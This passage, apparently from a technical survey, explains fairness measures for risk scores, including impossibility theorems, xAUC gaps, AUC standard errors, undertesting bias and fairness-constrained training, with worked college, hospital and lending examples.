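*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces conflicts of this kind to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that they were incompatible. The argument over COMPAS revived the subject. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a score can satisfy three conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for both groups' positive cases, and the same average score for both groups' negative cases.

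The proof that Matsui Smola and Smola give takes a few lines. Suppose that positive cases have an average score of $u$ in both groups, and negative cases an average of $v$. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so $\pi=\pi u+(1-\pi)v$ for each group. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

$$\pi_A-\pi_B=(\pi_A-\pi_B)(u-v).$$

If the base rates differ, $u-v$ must equal 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every positive case must score 1 and every negative case 0.

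In the college example, people who would complete the course have an average calibrated probability of 0.60 in A and 0.32 in B. For those who would not, the averages are 0.40 in A and 0.17 in B. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the theorem: if a score nearly meets all three conditions, then either it predicts almost perfectly or the groups have nearly equal base rates.

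Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a similar conflict for decisions made with a cutoff. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people above the cutoff who are positive cases. It determines how the two error rates are related:

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot\mathrm{TPR}.$$

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their true and false positive rates cannot both be equal, unless the rule makes no false positives. In the COMPAS data, Chouldechova found reoffending rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, so any cutoff with equal PPVs had to produce unequal error rates.

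A college can equalise error rates without changing a calibrated score by using a separate cutoff for each group. If it admits applicants from A whose probability of completing the course is above 50% and applicants from B whose probability is above 20%, then in each group it admits 69% of those who would complete the course and 31% of those who would not. But it then turns away an applicant from A with a 40% probability and admits one from B with 25%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates such cutoffs for groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. Equalising the error rates lowered PPV in the group with the 30% base rate from 68.5% to 53.9% and overall accuracy from 75.1% to 72.9%.

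### What the theorems imply for AUC

For a rating with only two values, such as high and low risk, Chouldechova's result also applies to these AUC conditions. The cells of the pair matrix are $\mathrm{AUC}(a,b)=(1+\mathrm{TPR}_a-\mathrm{FPR}_b)/2$. The within-group AUCs are equal if the groups have the same $\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$, and the xAUC gap is zero if they have the same $\mathrm{TPR}+\mathrm{FPR}$. Both conditions can hold only if the groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. So if the base rates differ and the PPVs are equal, the rating can have equal within-group AUCs or a zero xAUC gap, but not both, unless it makes no false positives.

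Scores with more values have more room to meet these conditions, because AUCs are averages and can match even when the underlying distributions differ. Suppose the college's test reveals nothing about applicants from A, who all get a probability of 0.5. Of every 100 applicants from B, 26 get a probability of 0.69, and 18 of them would complete the course. The other 74 get 0.027, and 2 of them would complete it. The score is calibrated in both groups. A's positive cases outrank 72 of B's 80 negative cases, and 18 of B's 20 positive cases outrank A's negative cases, so both xAUCs are 0.9 and the xAUC gap is zero. But the within-group AUCs are 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B. The gap is zero because the test is useless for A, which few people would call fair.

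A score can be calibrated and have equal within-group AUCs. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) explain in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* that the theorems, which are often misread on this point, rule out calibration together with separation. Separation requires a score to have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome. In their example, the base rates are two thirds and one third, the model gives everyone their true risk, and the groups' ROC curves are identical. They consider calibration and similar within-group ranking the right requirements for a risk score, and reject separation because it would penalise a model for being correct.

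They add that a score meeting both requirements may still be a poor way to ration something scarce. A group's share of the places might need to match its share of the positive cases, which would give B 29% of the college's places instead of 4%. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) credits earlier work with proving that calibration does not guarantee pairwise fairness, and the college example is one case of this.

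Matsui Smola and Smola prove more generally that if the data on two groups differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of tests and still fail another, even with equal base rates. The pair matrix is such a list, so an auditor who finds its four cells equal has ruled out only four specific differences between the groups.

### Two readings of the gap

On one view, the college's gap of 0.562 reflects a real difference in the chance of finishing the course. The score uses all the information available, and a probability of 50% means the same for everyone. Ranking by test result would put an applicant from B with a result of 0.6 and a 22% chance of finishing above an applicant from A with a result of 0.5 and a 50% chance. People who take this view object to treating two applicants differently when their chances are the same, which any method of closing the gap must do here. *Matched Pair Calibration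 for Ranking Fairness* (2023) describes the same disagreement in ranking systems, where critics object that equal error rates can require deliberately worse decisions for one group.

Critics of calibration reply that a college can easily satisfy it while treating people badly. If the college ignored the test and scored all applicants at their group's base rate, its scores would be perfectly calibrated, but it would admit every applicant from A before anyone from B. Even with the best use of the test, an applicant from B who would complete the course is a tenth as likely to get a place as an applicant from A who would also complete it, only because other members of B are less likely to finish.

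*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) observes that predictive parity tends to matter more to the decision-maker and error rates more to applicants, especially if applicants can influence their own outcomes. For example, in the college case, preparing well enough to complete the course raises an applicant's chance of a place from 7% to 32% in group A, but only from 0.2% to 3% in group B. Applicants from B therefore have little reason to prepare, which would keep their base rate low. If the college ranks applicants by test result instead, preparing raises the chance from 4% to 22% in both groups.

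The base rates may also be wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues note that recidivism tools predict future arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. If the records understate how often B's members succeed, a score calibrated to those records will too. Or the base rates may be accurate but result from past injustice, such as worse schools. The probabilities are then correct, and the dispute is over whether a college should use them to ration a course that might help undo the difference.

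The xAUC gap is 0.562 in each of these cases, so choosing between the interpretations requires evidence from outside the score on how the outcomes were recorded and why the base rates differ.

The harm from unequal error rates also depends on the penalty attached to a high score. Chouldechova considers a court that gives the maximum sentence to defendants rated high risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the average sentences of two groups differ by the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the maximum and minimum sentences. If a high-risk rating added 12 months, the gap of 21 percentage points that ProPublica found would make the average sentence of Black defendants who would not reoffend about two and a half months longer than that of white defendants who would not reoffend.

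### When the best possible model does better for one group

Within-group AUCs can also differ without any fault in the model. Comparing a model's performance between groups is called disaggregated evaluation, and auditors often treat a difference as evidence of unfairness. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) examines what such differences mean when the model is already as good as it can be.

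Suppose that a model gives every patient their exact risk, which takes one of four values. Each group has a base rate of 50%, but A's patients mostly have middling risks and B's patients mostly have extreme ones:

| Group | Share at 10% risk | Share at 40% risk | Share at 60% risk | Share at 90% risk | Within-group AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 0.708 |
| B | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0.888 |

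Raising A's AUC would require new information about the patients, because the outcome for someone at 40% or 60% risk is close to a coin toss. Without it, a developer could equalize the AUCs only by making the model worse for B.

Pfohl and colleagues classify the ways groups can differ. In a covariate shift, as in this example, the groups have different characteristics, but the same characteristics imply the same risk. In a label shift, the base rates differ, but positive cases have the same distribution of characteristics in both groups, and so do negative cases. Other kinds of shift change how characteristics relate to outcomes. Under every kind, even the best possible model may perform better for some groups than for others.

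The college example is a label shift, and Pfohl and colleagues' results predict what happened there. Under label shift, a model that doesn't use group membership as an input has scores that satisfy separation, but the best such model is not calibrated by group. The best model that does use group membership is calibrated by group but violates separation. Choosing whether to use group membership as an input therefore also means choosing which fairness condition to violate.

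They propose a controlled comparison to find out whether a difference in performance comes from a difference in patients. The analyst picks a variable, such as the patients' characteristics or the risk score, and reweights the whole population so that this variable has the same distribution as in one group. In the table above, reweighting the whole population to A's mix of risks gives it an AUC of 0.708, the same as A's, so the mix of risks fully accounts for A's low AUC.

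One study tested this on US census data by predicting who earns over $50,000 and who has public health insurance. Differences in personal characteristics explained much of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups when predicting income. They generally did not explain it when predicting insurance, where adding race or ethnicity as an input improved the model's predictions for nearly every group.

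Reweighting can make a bad model look acceptable, however. If the characteristics that matter are the same for both groups but the model uses them badly, its errors may be concentrated among kinds of people who are more common in one group. After reweighting, the poor performance would appear to result from the mix of people, although a better model could have made fewer errors. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend controlled comparisons alongside ordinary ones. They also assume that the data are representative and that accurate prediction serves the fairness goal.

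### Which cutoffs an AUC counts

Two groups can have equal within-group AUCs but unequal performance at the chosen cutoff. Suppose the college admits everyone with a probability above 50%. It then admits half of A and 6% of B. The Youden index (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) is 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38 for A and 0.19 − 0.03 = 0.16 for B, although both AUCs are 0.760.

Each group's AUC weights the cutoffs by the distribution of that group's own scores. In group B, 94% of the scores are below 50%, so B's AUC mostly reflects how well the score separates people at cutoffs the college doesn't use. The score works best for B at a cutoff of 20%, where the Youden index is also 0.38.

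The common weighting that *One Curve, Different Weights* proposes is a function $w$, where $w(s)$ is the probability that the decision-maker acts on a score of $s$. The measure for group $g$ is the average of $w$ among its positive cases minus the average among its negative cases:

$$J_g=\mathrm{E}[w(S)\mid Y=1,\ g]-\mathrm{E}[w(S)\mid Y=0,\ g].$$

Suppose the college admits everyone above 60%, admits half of those between 40% and 60% after an interview, and rejects everyone else. It then admits 68% of A's positive cases and 32% of its negative cases, so $J_A$ is 0.36. It admits 21% of B's positive cases and 4% of its negative cases, so $J_B$ is 0.17. If the policy is unknown, an analyst can repeat the calculation for several plausible policies. The paper also considers using the combined score distribution of both groups as the weight, but that weight depends on the mix of groups, and nobody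 has checked whether it is a sensible default.

This remedy makes the comparison consistent, but it doesn't remove the effect of base rates. The college's score is calibrated and the test is equally good for both groups, so $J_B$ is lower than $J_A$ only because a smaller share of B's members complete the course. The two interpretations of the xAUC gap also apply to this difference.

Comparing two models raises the same problem. In the paper's example, ten people apply for loans and five would repay. One model has an AUC of 0.80, but one of its top three applicants defaults. The other has an AUC of 0.72, but its top three all repay, so a lender with money for only three loans would do better with it. The statistician David Hand argued in 2009 that using AUC means evaluating each model with a different distribution of error costs. Peter Flach and colleagues replied that the distribution is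 the same for every model if the cutoff is the score of a randomly chosen person. The paper concludes that both sides are right about different interpretations of AUC.

Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Misuse of AUC* that choosing a model by AUC causes real harm in public policy. Every cutoff implies a judgement about how bad each type of error is, and they argue that relying on AUC hides that judgement behind a technical exercise. They examine PATTERN, which the US Department of Justice uses to estimate whether people released from federal prison will be rearrested or returned to custody. Its risk categories affect whether prisoners can earn credits towards earlier release. A 2020 report called it "a neutral assessment tool" because its AUCs were nearly equal across racial groups.

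That conclusion doesn't follow, because the AUCs in the college example are exactly equal but the xAUC gap is 0.562. Equal AUCs also don't mean that a high-risk label is equally reliable for each group. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) estimates that a tool with an AUC of 0.70 has a PPV of about 70% when half the population are positive cases, 25% when a tenth are, and 10% when 3% are. The Department has changed PATTERN's cutoffs several times, once partly to reduce racial and ethnic disparities. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues take these changes as proof that setting cutoffs is a policy decision.

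*On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* replies to them. It accepts that AUC does little to reveal differences between groups, but says the same of every common performance measure that doesn't penalise such differences. It suggests using a partial AUC, which covers only part of the ROC curve, when only some cutoffs matter. It also argues for keeping AUC when fairness is the concern, because developers often correct a model afterwards by giving each group its own cutoff, which requires a model that works well over a wide range of cutoffs.

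## Sampling error, wrong labels and uncertain group membership

Every AUC in a pair matrix is an estimate from a limited number of people, so two cells can differ by chance. They can also differ because some people's outcomes or group memberships are recorded incorrectly.

### The standard error of an AUC

Suppose a hospital tests a risk score on a group of 200 patients, 10 of whom have the outcome, and finds an AUC of 0.80. The group contains 1,900 positive-negative pairs. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,900), or about 0.009. The actual standard error is larger because each positive patient appears in 190 pairs, so one with an unusually low score is misranked in many pairs at once.

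Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues published the standard way of allowing for this in 1988. For each positive case in a cell, compute $V$, the share of the cell's negative cases that this person outranks. For each negative case, compute $W$, the share of the positive cases that outrank this person. Both sets of shares average to the AUC. With $P$ positive and $N$ negative cases, and with $s_V^2$ and $s_W^2$ as the sample variances of the two sets of shares, the standard error is

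$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_V^2}{P}+\frac{s_W^2}{N}}.$$

The standard error formula does not include the number of pairs. When the scores are normally distributed with equal variances and the AUC is 0.80, both sample variances are about 0.047, so the standard error is roughly 0.217 × √(1/P + 1/N).

| Positive cases | Negative cases | Pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190 | 1,900 | 0.070 |
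| 10 | 1,900 | 19,000 | 0.069 |
| 20 | 190 | 3,800 | 0.051 |
| 44 | 43 | 1,892 | 0.047 |

The 95% confidence interval for the hospital's group therefore runs from about 0.66 to 0.94. Ten times as many negative cases would barely narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 10 positive cases. The formula in Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper, which assumes a different distribution of scores, gives a larger standard error of 0.085.

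When a small cell has no ranking errors, the method gives a standard error of 0, which understates the uncertainty. Among the eight emergency patients, the shares in the cell for A's positive cases and B's negative cases are 0.5 and 1 on both sides, which gives an AUC of 0.75 with a standard error of 0.35. In the reverse cell every share is 1, so the AUC is 1 with a standard error of 0, even though the cell has only four patients.

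The bootstrap gives an interval without a formula. An analyst samples people from the data with replacement, recalculates the whole matrix and any gap of interest, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The analyst has to sample people, not pairs, and if one patient contributes many records, as in the Ontario study of delayed discharge, has to keep all of that patient's records together. The bootstrap also fails on the cell with an AUC of 1, because every new sample from it has an AUC of 1 too.

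### Differences between cells that share people

The two within-group AUCs have nobody in common, and neither do the two halves of an xAUC gap. In those cases the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. Cells in the same row of the matrix share their positive cases, however, and cells in the same column share their negative cases. A positive case who scores unusually high ranks well in both cells of a row, so the two estimates tend to err in the same direction. The variance of their difference is then

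$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

The college that ranks applicants by test result has 250 positive and 250 negative cases in group A, and 100 positive and 400 negative cases in group B. Every cell has a true AUC of 0.760. To test whether A's positive cases rank above B's negative cases less often than above A's own, the college compares two cells that both contain A's 250 positive cases. Treating the cells as independent gives a standard error of 0.028 for the difference. Accounting for the covariance reduces it to 0.019, because chance variation in which 250 positive applicants are in the data affects both cells almost equally.

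Ignoring the covariance therefore makes real differences between cells harder to detect, and it makes the interval for an average of cells too narrow. DeLong's method estimates the covariance from the same shares $V$ and $W$. The bootstrap includes it automatically, since a person drawn twice counts twice in every cell that includes them. Comparing two models on the same patients also requires the covariance, because both models' AUCs are computed from the same people.

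### Gaps that cannot be negative

Some summary measures can make a model look unfair because of random error alone. Suppose a model works equally well for ten groups, and each within-group AUC has a standard error of 0.05. The gap between the largest and smallest estimates will average 0.15, although the true gap is zero, and the estimated worst-group AUC will be about 0.08 too low on average. With five groups the average gap would be 0.12, so a model audited on more groups looks less fair.

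ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, has the same problem even with only two groups. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* reports simulations of classifiers whose true ROC curves were identical for both groups, with an AUC of 0.8, so the true ABROCA was 0. The median simulated ABROCA was 0.08 on 100 test cases, 0.04 on 500 and 0.03 on 1,000. The distribution is skewed towards high values. On 100 cases, the middle 95% of results started at 0.03, so someone who read that range as a confidence interval would wrongly conclude that the model was biased.

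In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, one of the two researchers then looked for a standard distribution that could supply significance thresholds for ABROCA and found none that fitted. The Weibull distribution came closest but was inaccurate at the extremes, where thresholds lie. The paper instead proposes a randomization test, in which the analyst shuffles the group labels many times, recalculates ABROCA after each shuffle, and takes the share of shuffled values above the observed one as the p-value.

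This test needs a lot of data. With 1,000 test cases, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when the groups' AUCs differed by 0.1 or more. Even with 2,000 cases, its chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 was well below 80%. Comparing the two AUCs directly wouldn't solve this. With 2,000 cases balanced between groups and outcomes, DeLong's formula implies about a 68% chance of detecting a difference between 0.80 and 0.75.

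In the simulations, power stayed low even with 2,000 cases when groups or outcomes were split 90:10. If both are split 90:10, the smaller group has 200 people, and 20 of them have the rarer outcome. The standard error of the AUC difference is then about 0.054, so a true difference of 0.1 is less than two standard errors. Many education studies have test sets of this size or smaller, so a finding of "no bias" from one of them is weak evidence that bias is absent.

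### Small groups and many tests

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, built an audit procedure for clinical risk scores and ran it on synthetic patients whose disparities they could control. They generated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and divided them in 15 ways, including by race, sex, income and insurance. Their main measure was the larger of the between-group differences in true positive rate and false positive rate at a cutoff.

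The procedure flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them. Roy and colleagues stress that a flag doesn't mean the group is treated fairly. By their calculation, an audit has a 9% chance of detecting a true error-rate gap of 0.05 with 500 people per group, 26% with 2,000, 73% with 8,000 and 88% with 12,000. The median group in their test data had 308 people.

They therefore recommend publishing the smallest detectable gap beside every result. For the true positive rate, this gap depends on the number of positive cases in the smallest group, because the rate is calculated only from positive cases. For AUC, the smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. For the hospital's group with 10 positive cases, that gap would be about 0.20 at best, even with a very large comparison group.

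The error-rate gap between age groups averaged 0.11 and was not significant for any disease, but the smallest detectable gap was 0.33, so the audit could not have shown that age groups were treated alike. The average gap was larger for race than for food security (0.27 against 0.19), yet the racial gap was significant for only 11 diseases, while the food-security gap was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine positive cases, and the smallest food-security group had 123. The smallest detectable gap is only a rough guide, because the gap for neighbourhood deprivation was 0.54, below its supposed minimum of 0.67, and was still significant for every disease.

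Dividing patients by race and insurance together gave the largest gap, 0.70. Much of that gap could be due to chance, because there were 14 groups and the smallest had about three positive cases. Roy and colleagues did not test this.

Testing 15 divisions for 16 diseases takes 240 tests, so about 12 would be significant at the 5% level even if every gap were zero. Roy and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the $i$-th with 0.05 × $i$/240, and counts every result up to the last one that passes as significant. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%. A pair matrix also needs a correction for multiple tests, since ten groups have 45 xAUC gaps.

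AUC gaps in the study were smaller than error-rate gaps. For one of the diabetes models, the largest within-group AUC gap between insurance groups was 0.10, while the error-rate gap was 0.55. Roy and colleagues attribute this to badly placed cutoffs, which change error rates without changing the ranking inside a group. The result is also likely because of how they created the disparity. They inflated some of the disadvantaged group's input variables without changing the patients' true risk, which shifts the group's scores relative to everyone else's. An xAUC gap would reflect such a shift, but they measured only within-group AUC. They also ran no significance tests on the AUC gaps, so the 0.10 is only descriptive.

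### When the records miss positive cases

More data doesn't help if the recorded outcomes are wrong. Hospitals often define an outcome by a test result and record untested patients as negative. If doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk, hospitals will record more of that group's sick patients as healthy.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 sick and 400 healthy patients, and a score has a true AUC of 0.85 in all four cells. Doctors find every sick patient in A but, at random, only half of those in B. B then has 450 recorded negatives, and one in nine of them is actually sick. A recorded positive outranks one of these missed patients only half the time, so any cell that uses B's negatives has an apparent AUC of 8/9 × 0.85 + 1/9 × 0.5 = 0.81.

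| Recorded positive case from | Recorded negative case from A | Recorded negative case from B |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| **Group B** | 0.85 | 0.81 |

An auditor would conclude that the score overstates the risk of B's healthy patients, and might lower B's scores to correct this. B's sick patients, whom doctors already miss more often, would then wait longer. But doctors usually test the patients who look sickest, so the missed patients tend to have low scores, and B's apparent AUC can be too high instead.

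In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) studied how such records affect models trained on them. They simulated patients with ten variables and a true risk that determined who was sick. The simulated doctors tested everyone above their group's risk threshold and 5% of the others. The researchers trained models on the recorded outcomes, then evaluated them against the true ones, which a real hospital wouldn't have.

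In the main experiment, one group had a higher average risk, and doctors tested its patients less and less. In the most extreme case, 68% of that group's patients were sick but recorded as negative. All figures in the table are percentages, and the gaps are in percentage points.

| | All sick patients tested | High-risk group undertested | Low-risk group undertested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC within low-risk group | 98.3 | 85.0 | 97.4 |
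| AUC within high-risk group | 99.0 | 90.0 | 98.4 |
| AUC gap | 0.7 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Higher xAUC | 99.6 | 93.8 | 99.4 |
| Lower xAUC | 95.7 | 77.0 | 93.7 |
| xAUC gap | 3.9 | 16.6 | 5.7 |

Undertesting the high-risk group widened the xAUC gap much more than the gap in within-group AUC. It also lowered AUC more in the low-risk group, whose records were correct, so an auditor couldn't tell from the within-group AUCs which group the doctors had undertested. Undertesting the low-risk group left nearly all its sick patients unrecorded but did little harm to the rankings, because that group had far fewer sick patients.

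Chang and colleagues also proved that, given enough data, undertesting causes no gap if the groups have the same variables and the same relationship between variables and disease. When that relationship differed, the gaps were larger. In one simulation, four of the ten variables had the opposite relationship to disease in one group. The AUC gap was 13.4 points with no undertesting and 26.6 points with severe undertesting, and the xAUC gap rose from 15.5 to 39.8 points.

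These simulations assume perfect tests and a disease that the variables predict exactly, so the sizes of the gaps won't carry over to real hospitals. The difference in testing may well exist there, though. In records from a Boston hospital, Chang and colleagues found that doctors ordered seven of nine common tests significantly less often for Black patients than for White patients. For example, 13.0% of Black patients' admissions included a blood culture, compared with 15.2% of White patients' admissions. This doesn't prove that Black patients were undertested, because the comparison did not adjust for how sick the patients were.

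### When group membership is only a probability

Many organisations don't know which group people belong to. LinkedIn has self-reported race or ethnicity for about 6% of its American members, and those who report it differ from the rest. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames and places of residence, to estimate the probability that a member belongs to each of six categories. The system never assigns anyone to a single category, and it deletes the probabilities after each audit.

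To calculate a group's AUC, Osoba and colleagues let every member count towards every group in proportion to these probabilities. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that person $i$ belongs to group $j$, and $s_i$ is that person's score, then

$$\mathrm{AUC}_j=\frac{\sum_{(i,l)}p_{ij}\,p_{lj}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_l]}{\sum_{(i,l)}p_{ij}\,p_{lj}},$$

where $i$ is a positive case and $l$ a negative case. Using one group's probabilities for $i$ and another's for $l$ would give an xAUC, although the paper covers only within-group AUC.

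One way to compute a weighted AUC is to sort everyone by score and add up the area under the weighted ROC curve, which covers all the pairs. Another is to draw random pairs and apply the formula to them, which is faster for very large datasets but adds sampling error. If a group is 10% of the population and its members are known with certainty, only 1% of random pairs fall inside it. Ten thousand random pairs then include about 100 from within the group, which adds a standard error of about 0.04. A million pairs reduce that to about 0.004.

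Encryption lets one team hold the group probabilities while another holds the scores and outcomes. The second team works out which person in each pair scored higher and encrypts the answer. The first team can weight and add up these encrypted answers without reading them, and only the totals are decrypted. In a test on a different ranking measure, the encrypted calculation came within 0.0003 of the known answer, so encryption adds almost no error. LinkedIn has designed the AUC versions but not yet put them into use.

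Uncertain membership adds much more. Take two groups of equal size with the same base rate, and suppose that each person's probability of belonging to their likelier group is $p$ and that these probabilities are accurate. Each group's figure then includes many people from the other group. If, within each group and outcome, scores are unrelated to the probabilities, both the within-group AUC gap and the xAUC gap shrink by a factor of $(2p-1)^2$:

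| Probability of the likelier group | Share of a group's weight on its true members | True gap of 0.10 appears as |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0.100 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 0.064 |
| 0.8 | 68% | 0.036 |
| 0.7 | 58% | 0.016 |

Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that uncertain membership probabilities push gaps towards zero. An analyst who trusts these assumptions can divide the measured gap by the factor, but this increases the standard error in the same proportion. Before the correction, the standard error is somewhat smaller than for a gap between known groups, because every person counts towards both groups and the errors in the two estimates are correlated, but this offsets only part of the increase. After the correction, an audit needs about 1.6 times as many people at a probability of 0.9, and about 6 times as many at 0.7, to be as precise as one with known groups. The assumptions can also fail.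 For example, members of a group who live in mostly White areas may get higher scores, and the estimate gives those members less weight. The resulting error can go in either direction.

LinkedIn's confidence intervals come from a bootstrap with about 1,000 resamples. They account for sampling error but not for errors in the probabilities of group membership. The company reports a disparity only when the groups' intervals don't overlap, which is stricter than an ordinary test of two independent groups. If both groups have the same standard error, their difference must be at least 3.9 times that standard error, compared with 2.8 times in the ordinary test. LinkedIn's groups aren't independent, since every member counts towards all of them. Two production audits, using other ranking measures, found no significant disparity, but the rule and the vague probabilities both make a real disparity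 harder to detect.

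## Training and adjusting scores to meet the conditions

Most of the conditions described so far require two probabilities about pairs of people to be nearly equal. Yao, Lin and Yang (2023), in *Stochastic Methods for AUC Optimization subject to AUC-based Fairness Constraints*, write them all in one form. A developer picks four sets of people, $G_1$, $G_1'$, $G_2$ and $G_2'$, and a tolerance $\kappa$, then looks for the score with the highest overall AUC that satisfies

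$$\big|\Pr(S_{G_1}>S_{G_1'})-\Pr(S_{G_2}>S_{G_2'})\big|\le\kappa,$$

where $S_G$ is the score of a random member of set $G$. For a limit on the xAUC gap, the two probabilities are the cross-group cells of the pair matrix, and for a limit on the difference between within-group AUCs, they are the cells on its diagonal. For pairwise statistical parity, the first two sets are everyone in A and everyone in B, and the second probability is simply one half.

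Training needs to maximise AUC as well as satisfy the fairness condition, because a score that gives everyone the same number satisfies the condition when ties count as half.

Some choices of the four sets make no sense as fairness conditions. For example, a condition could require A's positive cases to outrank B's negative cases as often as B's positive cases outrank A's positive cases. If the two groups had the same score distributions, the first probability might be 0.8 and the second would be 0.5, so a score that treats the groups alike would fail the condition. Vogel and colleagues therefore admit only conditions that hold whenever the groups have the same score distributions. They prove that every such condition combines five basic differences. One compares the two groups' positive cases, one compares their negative cases, and three are differences between cells of the pair matrix.

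### Replacing the count with a smooth loss

Developers usually train models by gradient descent, which changes the model's parameters in small steps in the direction that reduces a loss. A count of misranked pairs gives no such direction because its slope is zero almost everywhere. In the emergency room, a patient from A who will deteriorate scored 4, while a patient from B who won't deteriorate scored 5. As the first patient's score rises, the count stays the same until that score reaches 5.

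The usual solution is a surrogate, a smooth function of the margin, which is the positive case's score minus the negative case's score. Three are common in this work:

| Margin | Correct pair? | Logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-d})$ | Logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-d})$ | Squared loss, $(1-d)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | No | 0.27 | 1.31 | 4 |
| 0 | Tie | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0 |
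| 3 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.05 | 4 |

Training maximises the logistic function and minimises the two losses. Each has a nonzero slope at a margin of −1, so gradient descent can start to correct the order of the pair. None of them matches the count of correctly ordered pairs exactly. The squared loss, for example, penalises a pair ordered correctly with a margin of 3 as heavily as a pair in the wrong order by 1.

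A model can satisfy a fairness condition on the surrogate and still violate it on the real pairs. *FairPOT* gives this as a reason to adjust scores after training instead.

### Equal areas and equal points

The simplest way to train for fairness is to subtract a penalty from the quantity being maximised:

$$\mathrm{AUC}-\lambda\,|\text{gap}|.$$

A larger $\lambda$ penalizes the gap more heavily. Vogel and colleagues draw a batch of 100 people at each step and estimate the AUCs from 100 random pairs, because using every pair would be slow. The direction of the penalty should depend on which group is ahead, so every 50 steps they measure the gap on held-out data and adjust a multiplier between −1 and 1 accordingly.

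The first experiment used artificial data with two input variables. In one group, which made up 15% of the population, only the first variable predicted the outcome, and in the other group only the second did. A linear model trained only to maximize AUC relied mostly on the second variable. Its overall AUC was 0.79, but the within-group AUCs differed by 0.28. Adding a penalty on that difference eliminated it but lowered the overall AUC to 0.73, because equal within-group AUCs required equal weights on the two variables.

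Equal areas still don't guarantee equal error rates at the cutoff in use. In Vogel's example, a bank lends to applicants with high scores, and the positive cases are those who would repay. Defaulters have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and a random repayer from either group is equally likely to outrank a random defaulter. But if the bank sets a cutoff of 0.85, it rejects 30% of the repayers in one group and 60% in the other. At a cutoff of 0.72, it would reject 20% of the repayers in both groups, but it would also lend to about a quarter of the defaulters. Equal areas ensure only that the two ROC curves cross at some point, which the developer doesn't control.

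The alternative is to constrain the curves at chosen points. The developer chooses a share, such as a quarter, and finds the cutoff that this share of the first group's positive cases reach. Training then penalizes any difference between that share and the share of the second group's positive cases that reach the same cutoff. A matching penalty covers the negative cases. If the two groups' shares match at a few nearby points, they also nearly match in between, as long as neither group's scores bunch up or thin out too sharply. A bank that hasn't settled its cutoff can therefore use a few points to cover the whole range it might use.

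Vogel and colleagues trained neural networks with two hidden layers on four public datasets, using either kind of penalty. The fixed points were one eighth and one quarter, for both positive and negative cases. The gap in the table is the xAUC gap for the Adult data and a bank's marketing data. For German credit and COMPAS it is a pooled gap, which compares the people in each group who had one outcome with everyone who had the opposite outcome.

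| Dataset | Groups | AUC, no penalty | AUC, equal areas | AUC, fixed points | Gap, no penalty | Gap, equal areas | Gap, fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Men / women | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Adult | Men / women | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| COMPAS | Black / others | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Bank marketing | Aged 25–60 / others | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

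Requiring equal areas lowers AUC by 0.01 or 0.02, and imposing conditions at fixed points lowers it by up to 0.04. The German credit test set has only 300 people, so its differences of 0.01 and 0.02 mean very little.

Using fixed points had a further downside, but it brought a benefit on the Adult data. Without a penalty, 61% of low-earning men passed a cutoff that a quarter of low-earning women passed. That share fell to 42% with equal areas and to about a quarter, as intended, with fixed points. On the bank data, equal areas increased the difference between age groups near the top of the ranking, even though the xAUC gap shrank. Among customers who went on to buy the product, the difference at the one-quarter point rose from 4 to 37 percentage points. With fixed points it was 21, so they only partly worked there.

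### Raising the worst cell

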